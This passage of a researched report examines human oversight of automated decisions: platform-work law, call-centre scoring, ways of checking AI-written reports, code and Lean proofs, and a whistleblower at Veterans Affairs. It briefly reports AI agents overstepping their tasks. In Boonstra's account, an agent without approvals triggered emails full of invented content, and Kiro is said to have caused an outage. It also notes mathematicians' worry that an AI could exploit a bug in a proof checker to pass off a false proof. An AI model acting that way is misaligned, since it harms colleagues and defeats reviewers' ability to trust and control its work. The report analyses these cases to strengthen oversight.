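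Pooled data can reveal patterns that no individual driver could notice. A foundation called WIE International is suing Uber over automated pay and ride allocation, using trip records that drivers obtained through access requests. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, cites a preliminary analysis by the consultancy Oxera. In the Dutch data, 48 per cent of drivers ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, the share was 66.7 per cent and the average loss £5,337. These estimates come from the claimant's side, and drivers who suspected they were losing money may have been more likely to request their data.

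### When a score counts as the decision

Arguments about what a reviewer did may matter less when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. Someone who had been refused a loan had asked SCHUFA what data it used to calculate the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

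The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The article could apply to SCHUFA only if the agency itself was making a decision, and the court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, which SCHUFA did automatically. The score also had the significant effect the article requires, because the German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused a loan almost every time the score was low.

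The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the borrower would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The agency, which does know, would not have to explain it to the borrower.

The same reasoning could apply at work. Suppose a staffing agency's software gives warehouse workers a reliability score, and the warehouses dismiss almost everyone who scores below 40. The agency would probably be making automated decisions even if a warehouse manager signed each dismissal. The ruling does not specify how heavily the manager must rely on the score for the decision to count as the agency's. It is also less clear how far the ruling helps workers when one company both calculates and reviews the score, as Uber did.

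A second ruling, in February 2025, addressed what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness too low. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data to reach that result. It reasoned that the right to information exists so that people can contest automated decisions, which they can do only if they understand them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would therefore be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result.

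Such an explanation can be more useful than the aggregate weights that the Amsterdam court ordered to be disclosed. A driver who is told that cancelled trips make up 25 per cent of a company's fraud score still does not know why the software flagged her. If the company instead tells her that her account would have stayed open with four cancellations rather than nine, she can look up the nine trips and perhaps show that passengers cancelled five of them.

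The company in the Austrian case had also claimed trade secret protection. The Court of Justice held that a company that does so must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude disclosure in every case where a trade secret is at stake.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 for people who find work through apps, about 43 million of them according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Its rules on automated management cover self-employed people as well as employees. Under Articles 10 and 11:

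- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract.
- The platform must employ enough people to oversee its systems, and give them the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this work.
- At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated systems affect workers, with their representatives taking part.
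- Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. If the platform suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day this takes effect.
- Workers can ask the platform to review such a decision, and it must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, it must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

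Because the directive includes the words "or supported", a driver no longer has to prove that a human reviewer did nothing before asking for an explanation. This removes the circular limit in the Amsterdam ruling. The rule on suspensions also covers temporary blocks like those that led to the Dutch fine. But the directive does not define what a person must do to "take" a decision, so the dispute about Uber's two reviewers could arise again.

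The protection for overseers addresses a different weakness, which is that employers can punish staff for departing from the software's output. Amber Lynch said she lost her job at naviHealth partly because patients stayed longer than the software forecast. A platform that punished its reviewers for reinstating too many drivers would break this rule.

All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists alongside them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About half of the other countries were debating legislation. Germany had not published a draft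 by late September (Eurofound, 2026, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*).

Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. Until then, most platform workers in the EU have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

### Scoring every call

The directive does not protect employees outside platform work, such as call-centre staff. In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl criticises this gap. Supervisors used to judge call-centre staff by listening to a sample of their calls. Many employers now use sentiment analysis software to rate the emotional content of every call.

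For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 UK call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent of agents had their voices constantly recorded, typically with sentiment analysis. The representatives said the resulting scores could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 per cent.

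Some workers reported that their scores had fallen without explanation after the software arrived. Developers and managers assured staff that it analysed only the technical content of conversations. Many representatives doubted this and suspected that the software penalised accents or disadvantaged neurodivergent employees.

Scoring every call removes the luck involved when a supervisor happens to hear an agent's worst call, but it cannot remove a consistent error. If a regional accent lowered each score by five points, the agent's average would be five points too low whether the software scored 20 calls or 5,000. An employer could test for this by having managers grade a random set of calls without seeing the software's scores, then checking whether the gap between the two sets of scores differs across groups of staff.

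In some of the call centres, agents could ask a manager to review a call with a poor score, while in others such a review was hard to get. Workers appeared to feel less negative about the software where they could easily challenge scores and managers could correct them. This finding comes from the interviews and is not quantified. It concerns whether people felt fairly treated and does not establish that the corrected scores were more accurate. Employers who allow corrections may also treat their staff better in other ways. Many managers seemed to have only a limited understanding of how the software worked, which would make it hard for them to recognise a mistake.

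### Appealing alone or together

An individual appeal can restore an agent's bonus or a driver's account, and it is often the only remedy quick enough to help someone who has lost income. The IPS Journal article argues that an appeal should also protect the worker from serious harm during the review. But a person who appeals sees only their own case, so an agent with a low score cannot tell whether colleagues with the same accent also have low scores.

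Appeals also leave the rules unchanged. In a US labour dispute described in AlgorithmWatch's *People analytics in the workplace*, Amazon defended a warehouse worker's dismissal by saying that its system generated warnings and termination notices "automatically with no input from supervisors". The company presented this as proof of objectivity, although its managers had set the productivity targets. A worker who appealed could dispute the package count but would have had little chance of changing the target, which a union can negotiate.

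Collective action has also exposed unfair rules. Trade unions took the delivery company Deliveroo to court in Bologna, and in 2020 the court found that the company's ranking system discriminated against riders. Those who cancelled a booked session late could lose ranking, and with it access to the best shifts, even if they were ill or on strike. An individual rider might have noticed only that good shifts were becoming harder to get.

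Representatives can have the most influence before an employer adopts a system. In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of its works council, a body elected by the staff, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. AlgorithmWatch lists questions that works councils can ask management about such systems. Adams-Prassl describes how BT, a British telecoms company, consulted its maintenance workers while designing software to allocate their jobs. The software matched workers to jobs more accurately and saved money, and the workers kept some say over their schedules. Pannini and Benassi found that British call centres often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt AI, when there was little left to influence.

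Uber and Ola argued that explaining their fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help people evade the checks. These concerns are reasonable for some details. For example, drivers who knew that the software ignored detours shorter than two kilometres could keep their detours just under that length. But the concerns are a poor reason for refusing to tell drivers which trips the company thinks were fraudulent, since drivers already know what they did on those trips. The Court of Appeal held that withholding everything was disproportionate because the companies could have disclosed part of the information.

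AlgorithmWatch similarly suggests giving people full details unless they could use them to manipulate the result, in which case they would get a more general explanation. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, a set of demands the campaign group published in March 2026, proposes that collective agreements give workers access to information about algorithms, confidentially if necessary. Union representatives or an expert they appoint could then test the exact thresholds without revealing them to every driver. An accused driver would still need enough detail about the accusation to answer it.

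## Checking reports, code and proofs written by AI

An employee who asks an AI system for a report, a program or a proof has to decide whether to accept the result. An employee who passes it on unread leaves that decision to the software, like the refund clerk who approves refusals without opening the file. The harm usually comes later, when somebody relies on the work. Consultants, programmers and mathematicians have all had to work out how to check large amounts of AI-written material, and mathematicians have done the most to make their checks easy to repeat.

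### References that did not exist

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the software that automatically penalises welfare recipients, for instance by pausing their payments. The contract was worth nearly A$440,000. The department later wrote to the firm that it had wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended, and had expected "the highest level of quality assurance".

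Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited some works that did not exist. The Australian Financial Review published these concerns on 22 August. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces a press article, reports three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment in a leading case about Robodebt. According to DigiconAsia, Rudge identified up to 20 fictitious references in all, including a book falsely attributed to a real law professor.

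Deloitte was discussing the article with a government official by 25 August. The department put a corrected version of the report online on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend in much of the country. It removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, but DEWR's notice (2025) mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The department replaced the report again in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

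The firm disclosed that it had used generative AI only after the errors came out. In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI* reported that the firm had agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The repayment came to A$98,000. By December, finance officials were checking the quality of the firm's work for the rest of the public service.

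Searching for each title in a library catalogue, then opening the judgment and searching it for the quoted words, would have caught these errors. Checking 150 references at three minutes each would take seven and a half hours and require no knowledge of welfare law. A failed search is a good reason to ask the writer for a copy, but it does not prove that the work is invented, since some genuine reports are hard to find.

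This check shows only that a source exists. Someone still has to read the relevant passage to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

Deloitte's corrected *Statement of Assurance* (2025) says the changes "in no way impact or affect" its findings and recommendations. That may well be true, because the firm was comparing a computer system with policy and business rules, and much of that work probably did not depend on academic literature. But if the conclusions stand without the deleted sources, those sources were never evidence for them. A reader who learns that nobody looked up the references also has less reason to trust the parts that are harder to check, such as the analysis of the software. The department similarly warned in its letter that the errors could undermine the report's substance and credibility.

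### Passing the work to a colleague

Most poor AI-written work never reaches a newspaper, because a colleague receives it and has to deal with it. Researchers at BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab call it "workslop". Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) quotes their description of it as content that "appears polished but lacks real substance".

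BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025. Forty per cent had received AI-generated "workslop" in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. Respondents estimated that 15.4 per cent of all the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. It came most often from co-workers, but staff sent 18 per cent of it to their managers.

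BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40 per cent of employees who received it, since 4,000 people at $186 a month comes to $8.9 million a year. Averaged over the whole workforce, the cost is about $74 per employee per month.

These numbers are rough because respondents judged for themselves whether a document was AI-generated and worthless, and estimated from memory how long it took to deal with. They may have blamed AI for some ordinary bad writing. BetterUp also has an interest in the result, as it presents its own coaching platform as the remedy in the infographic that describes the survey method. Another BetterUp page, *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, gives the sample as 1,004 people.

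The survey is more useful for showing who does the checking. Suppose an analyst saves an hour by sending four colleagues an AI summary without reading it, and each colleague spends half an hour finding out that it is wrong. The team has lost an hour overall, but the analyst's timesheet shows a gain. If the analyst had spent 20 minutes checking the summary first, the team would have saved time overall.

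### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Programmers have long reviewed each other's code before it takes effect, so companies that adopt AI for coding already have a human check in place. A question arose publicly at Amazon about whether this review still works when AI produces far more code.

In December 2025 Amazon's cloud division had two outages that reporters linked to its AI coding tools. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* reports that in one of them, Amazon had assigned its AI agent Kiro to fix some problems, and the agent brought down a service for 13 hours, mostly for users in parts of mainland China. Amazon called both outages extremely limited and blamed its employees. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that a far bigger outage that October, which affected Reddit and Fortnite, had nothing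 to do with AI tools. An error in the system that translates web addresses caused it.

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week. In one, customers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices for six hours. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note for an internal meeting mentioned a "trend of incidents" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts this and includes Amazon's reply that the meeting was a routine weekly review.

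According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that there was no such requirement, and in a blog post it called reports of new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools "false".

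According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, however, internal documents reported by several outlets describe a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that customers depend on directly, such as ordering and payments. The aim was to add "controlled friction" to changes in those systems. Both accounts could be accurate if the reset applied to every change in those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

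Amazon wrote that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one was connected with AI. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". In the same post, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let one engineer's mistake spread too far. People followed outdated instructions long before AI, but they could see the date on an old wiki page when they opened it. An engineer who gets the same advice from a fluent assistant may not know that the page exists. If the tool showed the page and the date of its last edit next to its advice, engineers could check the advice with almost no effort.

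A rule that applied only to AI-written code would not have covered this change, because a person made it. The rule on AI-assisted changes that the Financial Times described would have covered it, but would have relied on the engineer to mention the assistance.

Senior approval is limited by the senior engineer's time. If ten engineers each submit eight changes a day and every change deserves 15 minutes, the reviewer needs 20 hours a day. In an eight-hour day with no other work, the reviewer can spend only six minutes on each change. Amazon had also laid off about 30,000 corporate employees since October 2025, many of them middle managers. Reserving the extra scrutiny for the 335 most critical systems is a more realistic use of scarce reviewers than requiring senior approval for every change.

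### Approval fatigue

In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Lee Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in the Office of the CTO at Google Cloud, describes how her team of people and AI agents faced a pull request too large for any one reviewer to understand. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. The team tried to split up the request, but the parts depended on each other and one was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week, the main version of the code was broken.

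The team then changed how it reviews:

- Automatic tools check the form of the code, and AI-generated tests must cover it.
- Reviewers stopped correcting the style of disposable AI-written code and concentrate on the overall design.
- A reviewer can approve a change on condition that it passes its tests, which avoids 12-hour waits for colleagues elsewhere.
- Every pull request comes with an AI-generated guide to what changes, what might break and how risky it is.

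Boonstra also describes "approval fatigue". Agents kept asking developers to approve small steps, such as an improvement to a single line, and the developers began clicking "Approve" by reflex. Rubber-stamping can develop this way even without a hostile manager or an impossible deadline. Each request is trivial and nearly always fine, so reading it seems pointless, and developers are already used to approving without reading when a dangerous request arrives. The team responded with quiet hours, during which agents cannot send requests, and a weekly session in which developers share patterns that their agents have found.

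Boonstra let an agent act without any approvals and told it to create a button. The agent clicked the new button, which was meant for an email agent, and connected to an old agent that had no safeguards. Fifty colleagues received emails full of invented content. The team now uses a policy engine, software that checks whether an agent has permission before it uses any tool. Fatigue does not affect these checks, and people have fewer requests to judge.

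This is one team's account, published by a company that sells AI coding tools, and Boonstra gives no figures for how many faults the new process catches. Two of the measures use AI to check AI-written work, and a test written by the agent that wrote the code may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

Suppose the shop that sold the cracked kettle allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but an agent writing the refund software assumes the 30 days start on the order date. A customer orders on 20 February, receives the kettle on 1 March and complains on 25 March. That is 24 days after delivery but 33 days after ordering, so the software refuses the refund. If the agent also writes the test for this case, it will set a refusal as the correct result, and the software will pass. A clerk who wrote the test from the printed policy would set a refund as the correct result, and the software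 would fail.

AI-generated tests are still useful because they catch later changes that accidentally alter how the program behaves. People can then focus on the few cases that define what the program is supposed to do.

AI developers rely on AI for code more than almost anyone. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that its model Claude had written over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September. Code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Google DeepMind reported the same month that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

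The two percentages do not conflict, because a person can direct a change while software writes the code. Neither measures the share of code that people read. An engineer who spent 48 minutes a day reading a colleague's code in 2024 would need 36 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace. Engineers cannot thoroughly read everything at that volume, so they have to choose what to look at and leave the rest to automatic checks.

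### What a proof checker establishes

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

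In a long proof, only a specialist who follows the argument line by line is likely to notice a wrong plus or minus sign. When OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems in a public challenge in February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs "is hard to establish without expert review". There are not enough experts to read hundreds of proofs overnight.

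About 45 per cent of the October papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking. If a proof goes from *x* − 3 = 5 to *x* = 2, the kernel rejects it, however convincing the surrounding text. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

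A proof that the kernel accepts establishes the formal statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The formal statement then looks right but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

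That slip is harmless, because the kernel would reject any attempt to prove a false statement. A true statement that is easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous. If the code covered only the case *n* = 4, which Fermat himself proved, the kernel would accept a correct proof of it, and a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" might believe that the computer had confirmed the whole theorem.

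Something close to this happened in the October release. In about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or 13 per cent, the code does not contain the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from partway through the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but people could easily assume that the code covering only intermediate results covered more.

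A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements quickly. The comparison can take longer when the theorem uses terms that Lean's standard library, Mathlib, does not yet define, because those definitions must be checked too. The company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To be sure that the formal statement is right, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. For now, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake in the list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

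Someone must also run the check, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of code, the company asked Buzzard to look at it. He first isolated the code on his own computer in case it deleted his files, but the computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary use of a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

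Finally, the kernel is software and can have bugs. AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and some mathematicians worried that an AI system might exploit one to pass off a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) wrote that this was still a theoretical concern and that he had seen no AI agent try it without being asked. The usual precaution is to recheck a proof with several programs written by different people, because they are unlikely to share a bug. With Claude's help, Breitner built another checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it is consistent. Mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

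Adding more checkers protects only against faults in the checkers. If the code covers only the case *n* = 4, all of them will accept the proof. Similarly, a second signature helps only if the second person could notice something the first could not. If both of Uber's reviewers relied on the same fraud score, the second signature added little.

### Checks that colleagues can repeat

Reports, programs and proofs need different checks, and the table compares one for each.

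| Check | What a colleague needs | What a pass establishes | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a reference | The title and a search engine | The source exists | Whether it supports the sentence |
| Running a test written from the policy | The code, the test and a way to run it | The program gives the right answer in the tested cases | Whether those cases are enough |
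| Rechecking a Lean proof | The code and sometimes a large computer | The formal statement follows | Whether it is the intended statement |

Each of these checks gives the same answer to anyone who performs it, unlike a reviewer's opinion that a report "reads well" or a manager's assurance that a system is working as intended. A concern backed by such a check is also harder to dismiss. An editor could confirm Rudge's findings without trusting him or knowing any law. Senior staff could dismiss Luke Baker's questions about the Robodebt debts more easily because he had no calculation to show them.

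The easiest checks also reduce what a person has to read. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results with a file listing the twelve main theorems, exactly where each appears in the code and the assumptions it uses. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a reader can compare twelve statements with the paper instead of going through 249 pages. The file also states that only AI agents had reviewed the work so far, so readers can tell that it had not been peer reviewed. A consultant could similarly attach a list of sources to a report, with a link to each source and the sentence from it that supports the report's claim.

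A check can take very little effort to repeat once somebody has set it up. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command that rechecks a Lean proof in an isolated environment, and a stricter version that uses several checkers. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The clerk's test of the refund policy would take some thought to write, but anyone could rerun it quickly each time the software changed.

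Written instructions let people use a method without the inventor's help. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives precise steps that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. An office equivalent might fit on one page, listing the cases to try, the expected answers, the reason for each and the person to tell if one fails. Colleagues can then both use the method and point out its faults, such as the lack of a case involving a late delivery.

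AI can also do part of the checking, provided that a person can confirm what it finds. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to examine a few dozen published papers over several months. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written in 2023, in a section with a calculation that had long seemed doubtful. Confirming a mistake in a known line is much quicker than searching a whole paper for it. However, nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers it didn't flag.

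OpenAI was also more open about the October errors than the department was about replacing the Deloitte report. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a public repository with set procedures for revising papers. The company recorded there which manuscripts it was withdrawing and why, so anyone who had already built on one of the three manuscripts could find out what was wrong with it. The department's notice mentioned corrections to footnotes, so its readers had no reason to suspect that some of the sources had never existed.

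### Does checking cost more than the AI saves?

A common objection is that careful checking uses up the time AI was supposed to save. Some evidence supports this. An analysis of 164,000 workers by the software company ActivTrak, which Roytburg cites, found that time spent on email and messaging more than doubled after people adopted AI tools, while uninterrupted work fell by 9 per cent. However, the analysis did not measure checking separately, and people who take up new tools may be getting busier anyway. Boonstra gives more direct evidence, since her team's work slowed down at the point where people had to review it.

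The objection treats two separate calculations as one. One is whether a particular check is worth doing. If the check costs *c* and has a probability *p* of finding a serious error that would cause a loss *L*, it is worth doing when *c* is less than *pL*. At A$300 an hour, seven and a half hours of looking up references would cost A$2,250. Deloitte repaid A$98,000, so the check would have been worthwhile if the chance of finding invented sources was more than 2.3 per cent. Including the damage to the firm's reputation would lower that threshold.

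The other calculation is whether AI still saves time after the checks. Suppose it saves a consultant 40 hours of drafting. Looking up the references leaves a gain of more than 32 hours. Reading the relevant part of all 150 sources, at half an hour each, takes another 75 hours, but a consultant who wrote the report without AI would have had to read them too, so AI still saves the 40 hours of drafting. It appears to save the 75 hours as well only if the reading is skipped.

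Cigna's savings on small claims also depended on skipping the ordinary review. When an organisation complains that review would eliminate its savings, some of those savings may have come from skipping work it had promised to do.

The objection is strongest for code. Understanding someone else's program can take nearly as long as writing it. A person who wrote the program already understands much of it, so review is often extra work when an AI agent does the writing. A team can reduce that work by refusing changes that are too large for one person to follow, and by reviewing a payment system more closely than an internal dashboard. If a change matters and the team has no time to check it, its remaining option is to make fewer changes.

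In formal proof, by contrast, most of the effort used to go into writing the Lean code, which took people months or years. AI now does most of that writing, and a computer could already check the finished proof quickly, so people only have to read the statement and its definitions. Few other kinds of work can be checked this way, because an employer's policy or a patient's needs cannot usually be written down as exactly as a theorem.

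Whose time checking takes also affects whether anyone checks AI-written work. The person who uses AI saves time, but a colleague, a senior engineer or a client often spends that time checking the result. A company that counts only the reports delivered or the changes submitted will see the time saved but not the reviewers' hours, and will tend to set targets that leave no time for review.

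## The Veterans Affairs fellow who tested an AI tool and lost his post

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) receives more than 1.5 million claims a year for disability compensation and pensions. In the late 2010s it began using an AI tool to sort new claims, and the government publicised the staff time this saved. A fellow at the department followed claims through to a decision and concluded that the tool was making veterans wait longer. The VA removed him from his post in July 2021, while it was withdrawing the tool. In September 2026 an appeals court allowed his whistleblowing case to proceed.

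### What the tool did

Veterans describe their conditions in their own words, and someone has to translate each description into a VA category before work on the claim can start. The Claims Attributes tool, known inside the VA as CAAPI, used machine learning to do this. In an example from *Using AI to reduce Veteran wait time for benefits claims*, a success story from the General Services Administration, the tool classified "ringing in my ears" as hearing loss, and the veteran could then get an appointment with an audiologist.

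Staff still gathered the evidence and rated each disability, and the tool did not decide who received money. But its classification took effect before anyone had checked it, and an error could misroute the claim. According to the Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Using machine learning to deliver veterans’ benefits faster*, the share of claims that entered the system without manual work rose from 6.9 per cent in June 2019 to 40.5 per cent a year later.

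GSA credited the tool with processing more than 400,000 claims and saving $1.5 million in direct labour costs, or about $3.75 per claim. Those figures cover only the first step. If the tool also added five days to each of those claims, veterans would have waited two million extra days in total.

### Four months of warnings

The fellow belonged to the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a programme that brings technologists into government, and joined the VA in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for decisions. Santiago (2026) describes what happened next in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, drawing on the appeal court's opinion. No hearing has yet tested the fellow's allegations.

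The VA was promoting the tool as a way to cut three to five days from each decision. The fellow tested it and found that it "was giving wrong predictions". In March 2021 he told his supervisor that the claimed gains "were not tethered to the truth". He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool delayed them by five days on average, and complicated claims by nine weeks. The delay could have fallen entirely on a small share of claims, since a nine-week delay to complicated claims alone would produce a five-day average if they made up only 8 per cent of the total.

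In April he described the problems in a blog post, which the VA approved. The department then repackaged the tool and put it back into use, but by his account it did not change the underlying classifier. In May he went to the chief technology officer. In July the VA withdrew the tool because its model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. The VA removed the fellow, whose performance rating was "Fully Successful", on 7 July.

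The VA's reason for the withdrawal supports what he first told his supervisor, that the promised gains were unfounded, but it does not support his later finding that the tool did harm.

### Comparing claims with and without the tool

The fellow compared how long claims took with and without the tool, whereas developers usually judge a classifier by how often its labels are right. Comparing times can expose a fault that nobody would notice in a single file, because a claim that takes 88 days looks much like one that takes 83.

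*Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap* (Oguntade, 2021) shows how the same tool's method works, using 103 million records of activity on disability claims between January 2020 and January 2021. Oguntade was also a Presidential Innovation Fellow at the VA and reached the same five-day figure. Santiago does not name the fellow in the court case and dates his post to April, whereas Oguntade's post appeared on a government website in June.

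| Average per claim | Entered by the tool | Entered manually |
|---|---|---|
| Time from receipt to entry in the system | 3.6 days | 3.8 days |
| Share of recorded conditions that staff did not later remove | 83% | 81% |
| Time from entry to the last change in the list of conditions | 62 days | 55 days |
| Offices that worked on the claim | 3 | 2 |
| Conditions the veteran listed | 9 | 11 |
| Time from receipt to completion | 88.2 days | 83.0 days |

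The tool looks slightly better than the manual process on the first two rows, and a manager who saw only those would have kept it. The delay came later, when staff kept adding and deleting conditions for a week longer. The 83 per cent is also a generous measure of accuracy, because it falls when staff delete an entry but not when the tool misses a condition or a mistake goes uncorrected.

Oguntade's figures also cast doubt on the promised saving of three to five days. He fitted a formula to the manually entered claims to estimate how much each step added to the total wait, and found that each day saved at entry shortened it by 0.7 days. Entry took only 3.8 days, so even a tool that did it instantly and perfectly would have saved about 2.6 days.

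He published the formula, so readers can check his other conclusions, and one looks wrong. He reported that using one fewer office would save almost five days per claim. But the formula includes a squared term for the number of offices, and going from two offices to one saves only about 2.2 days. The slip does not affect the comparison between the two groups of claims.

### What the comparison has to control for

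Chance is unlikely to explain the five-day gap. Processing times in Oguntade's data had a standard deviation of about 72 days, but if 716,000 claims with that spread were divided evenly between the two routes, chance would typically move the difference between the averages by less than a fifth of a day. However, a large sample does not correct for differences in the kinds of claims that took each route.

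Suppose simple claims take 60 days and complicated ones 140, with or without the tool. If 80 per cent of the tool's claims are simple, they average 76 days. If only half of the manual claims are simple, they average 100. The tool then appears to save 24 days although it has changed nothing. In Oguntade's data this bias probably favoured the tool, because its claims listed fewer conditions, yet they still took 5.2 days longer. His formula adds about a quarter of a day for each condition, so adjusting for the difference would widen the gap to roughly 5.7 days.

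The number of conditions is only one measure of a claim's difficulty. Most veterans sent their claims by post or fax, and those who applied online may have differed from them in age, health or the help they had. An analyst would want to compare claims of the same type, such as first claims or requests to increase an existing rating, that were submitted the same way.

The 13-month window could also have skewed the comparison, because Oguntade counted only claims that the VA both received and closed within it. A claim from January 2020 could take a year and still be included, but one from November counted only if the VA finished it within about three months. If the tool's share of claims kept growing during 2020, more of its claims came late in the period, which would have made it look faster than it was. Comparing claims received in the same month, and following all of them to a decision,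 would remove this distortion.

An analyst should not adjust for every difference between the two groups of claims. Claims classified by the tool passed through three offices on average, and those classified manually passed through two. If wrong classifications sent claims to the wrong office, the extra office is part of the harm, and comparing only claims that passed through the same number of offices would hide some of the delay. If the tool's claims would have needed more offices anyway, the analyst should adjust for the difference. The analyst cannot tell from the data alone which is true.

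The VA could have avoided most of these difficulties by randomly assigning new claims to the tool or to staff. The two groups of claims would then have been alike on average, even in ways nobody had recorded. The VA would also have needed to check whether the decisions were correct, since a tool can speed up claims by causing staff to overlook evidence.

### What federal law protects

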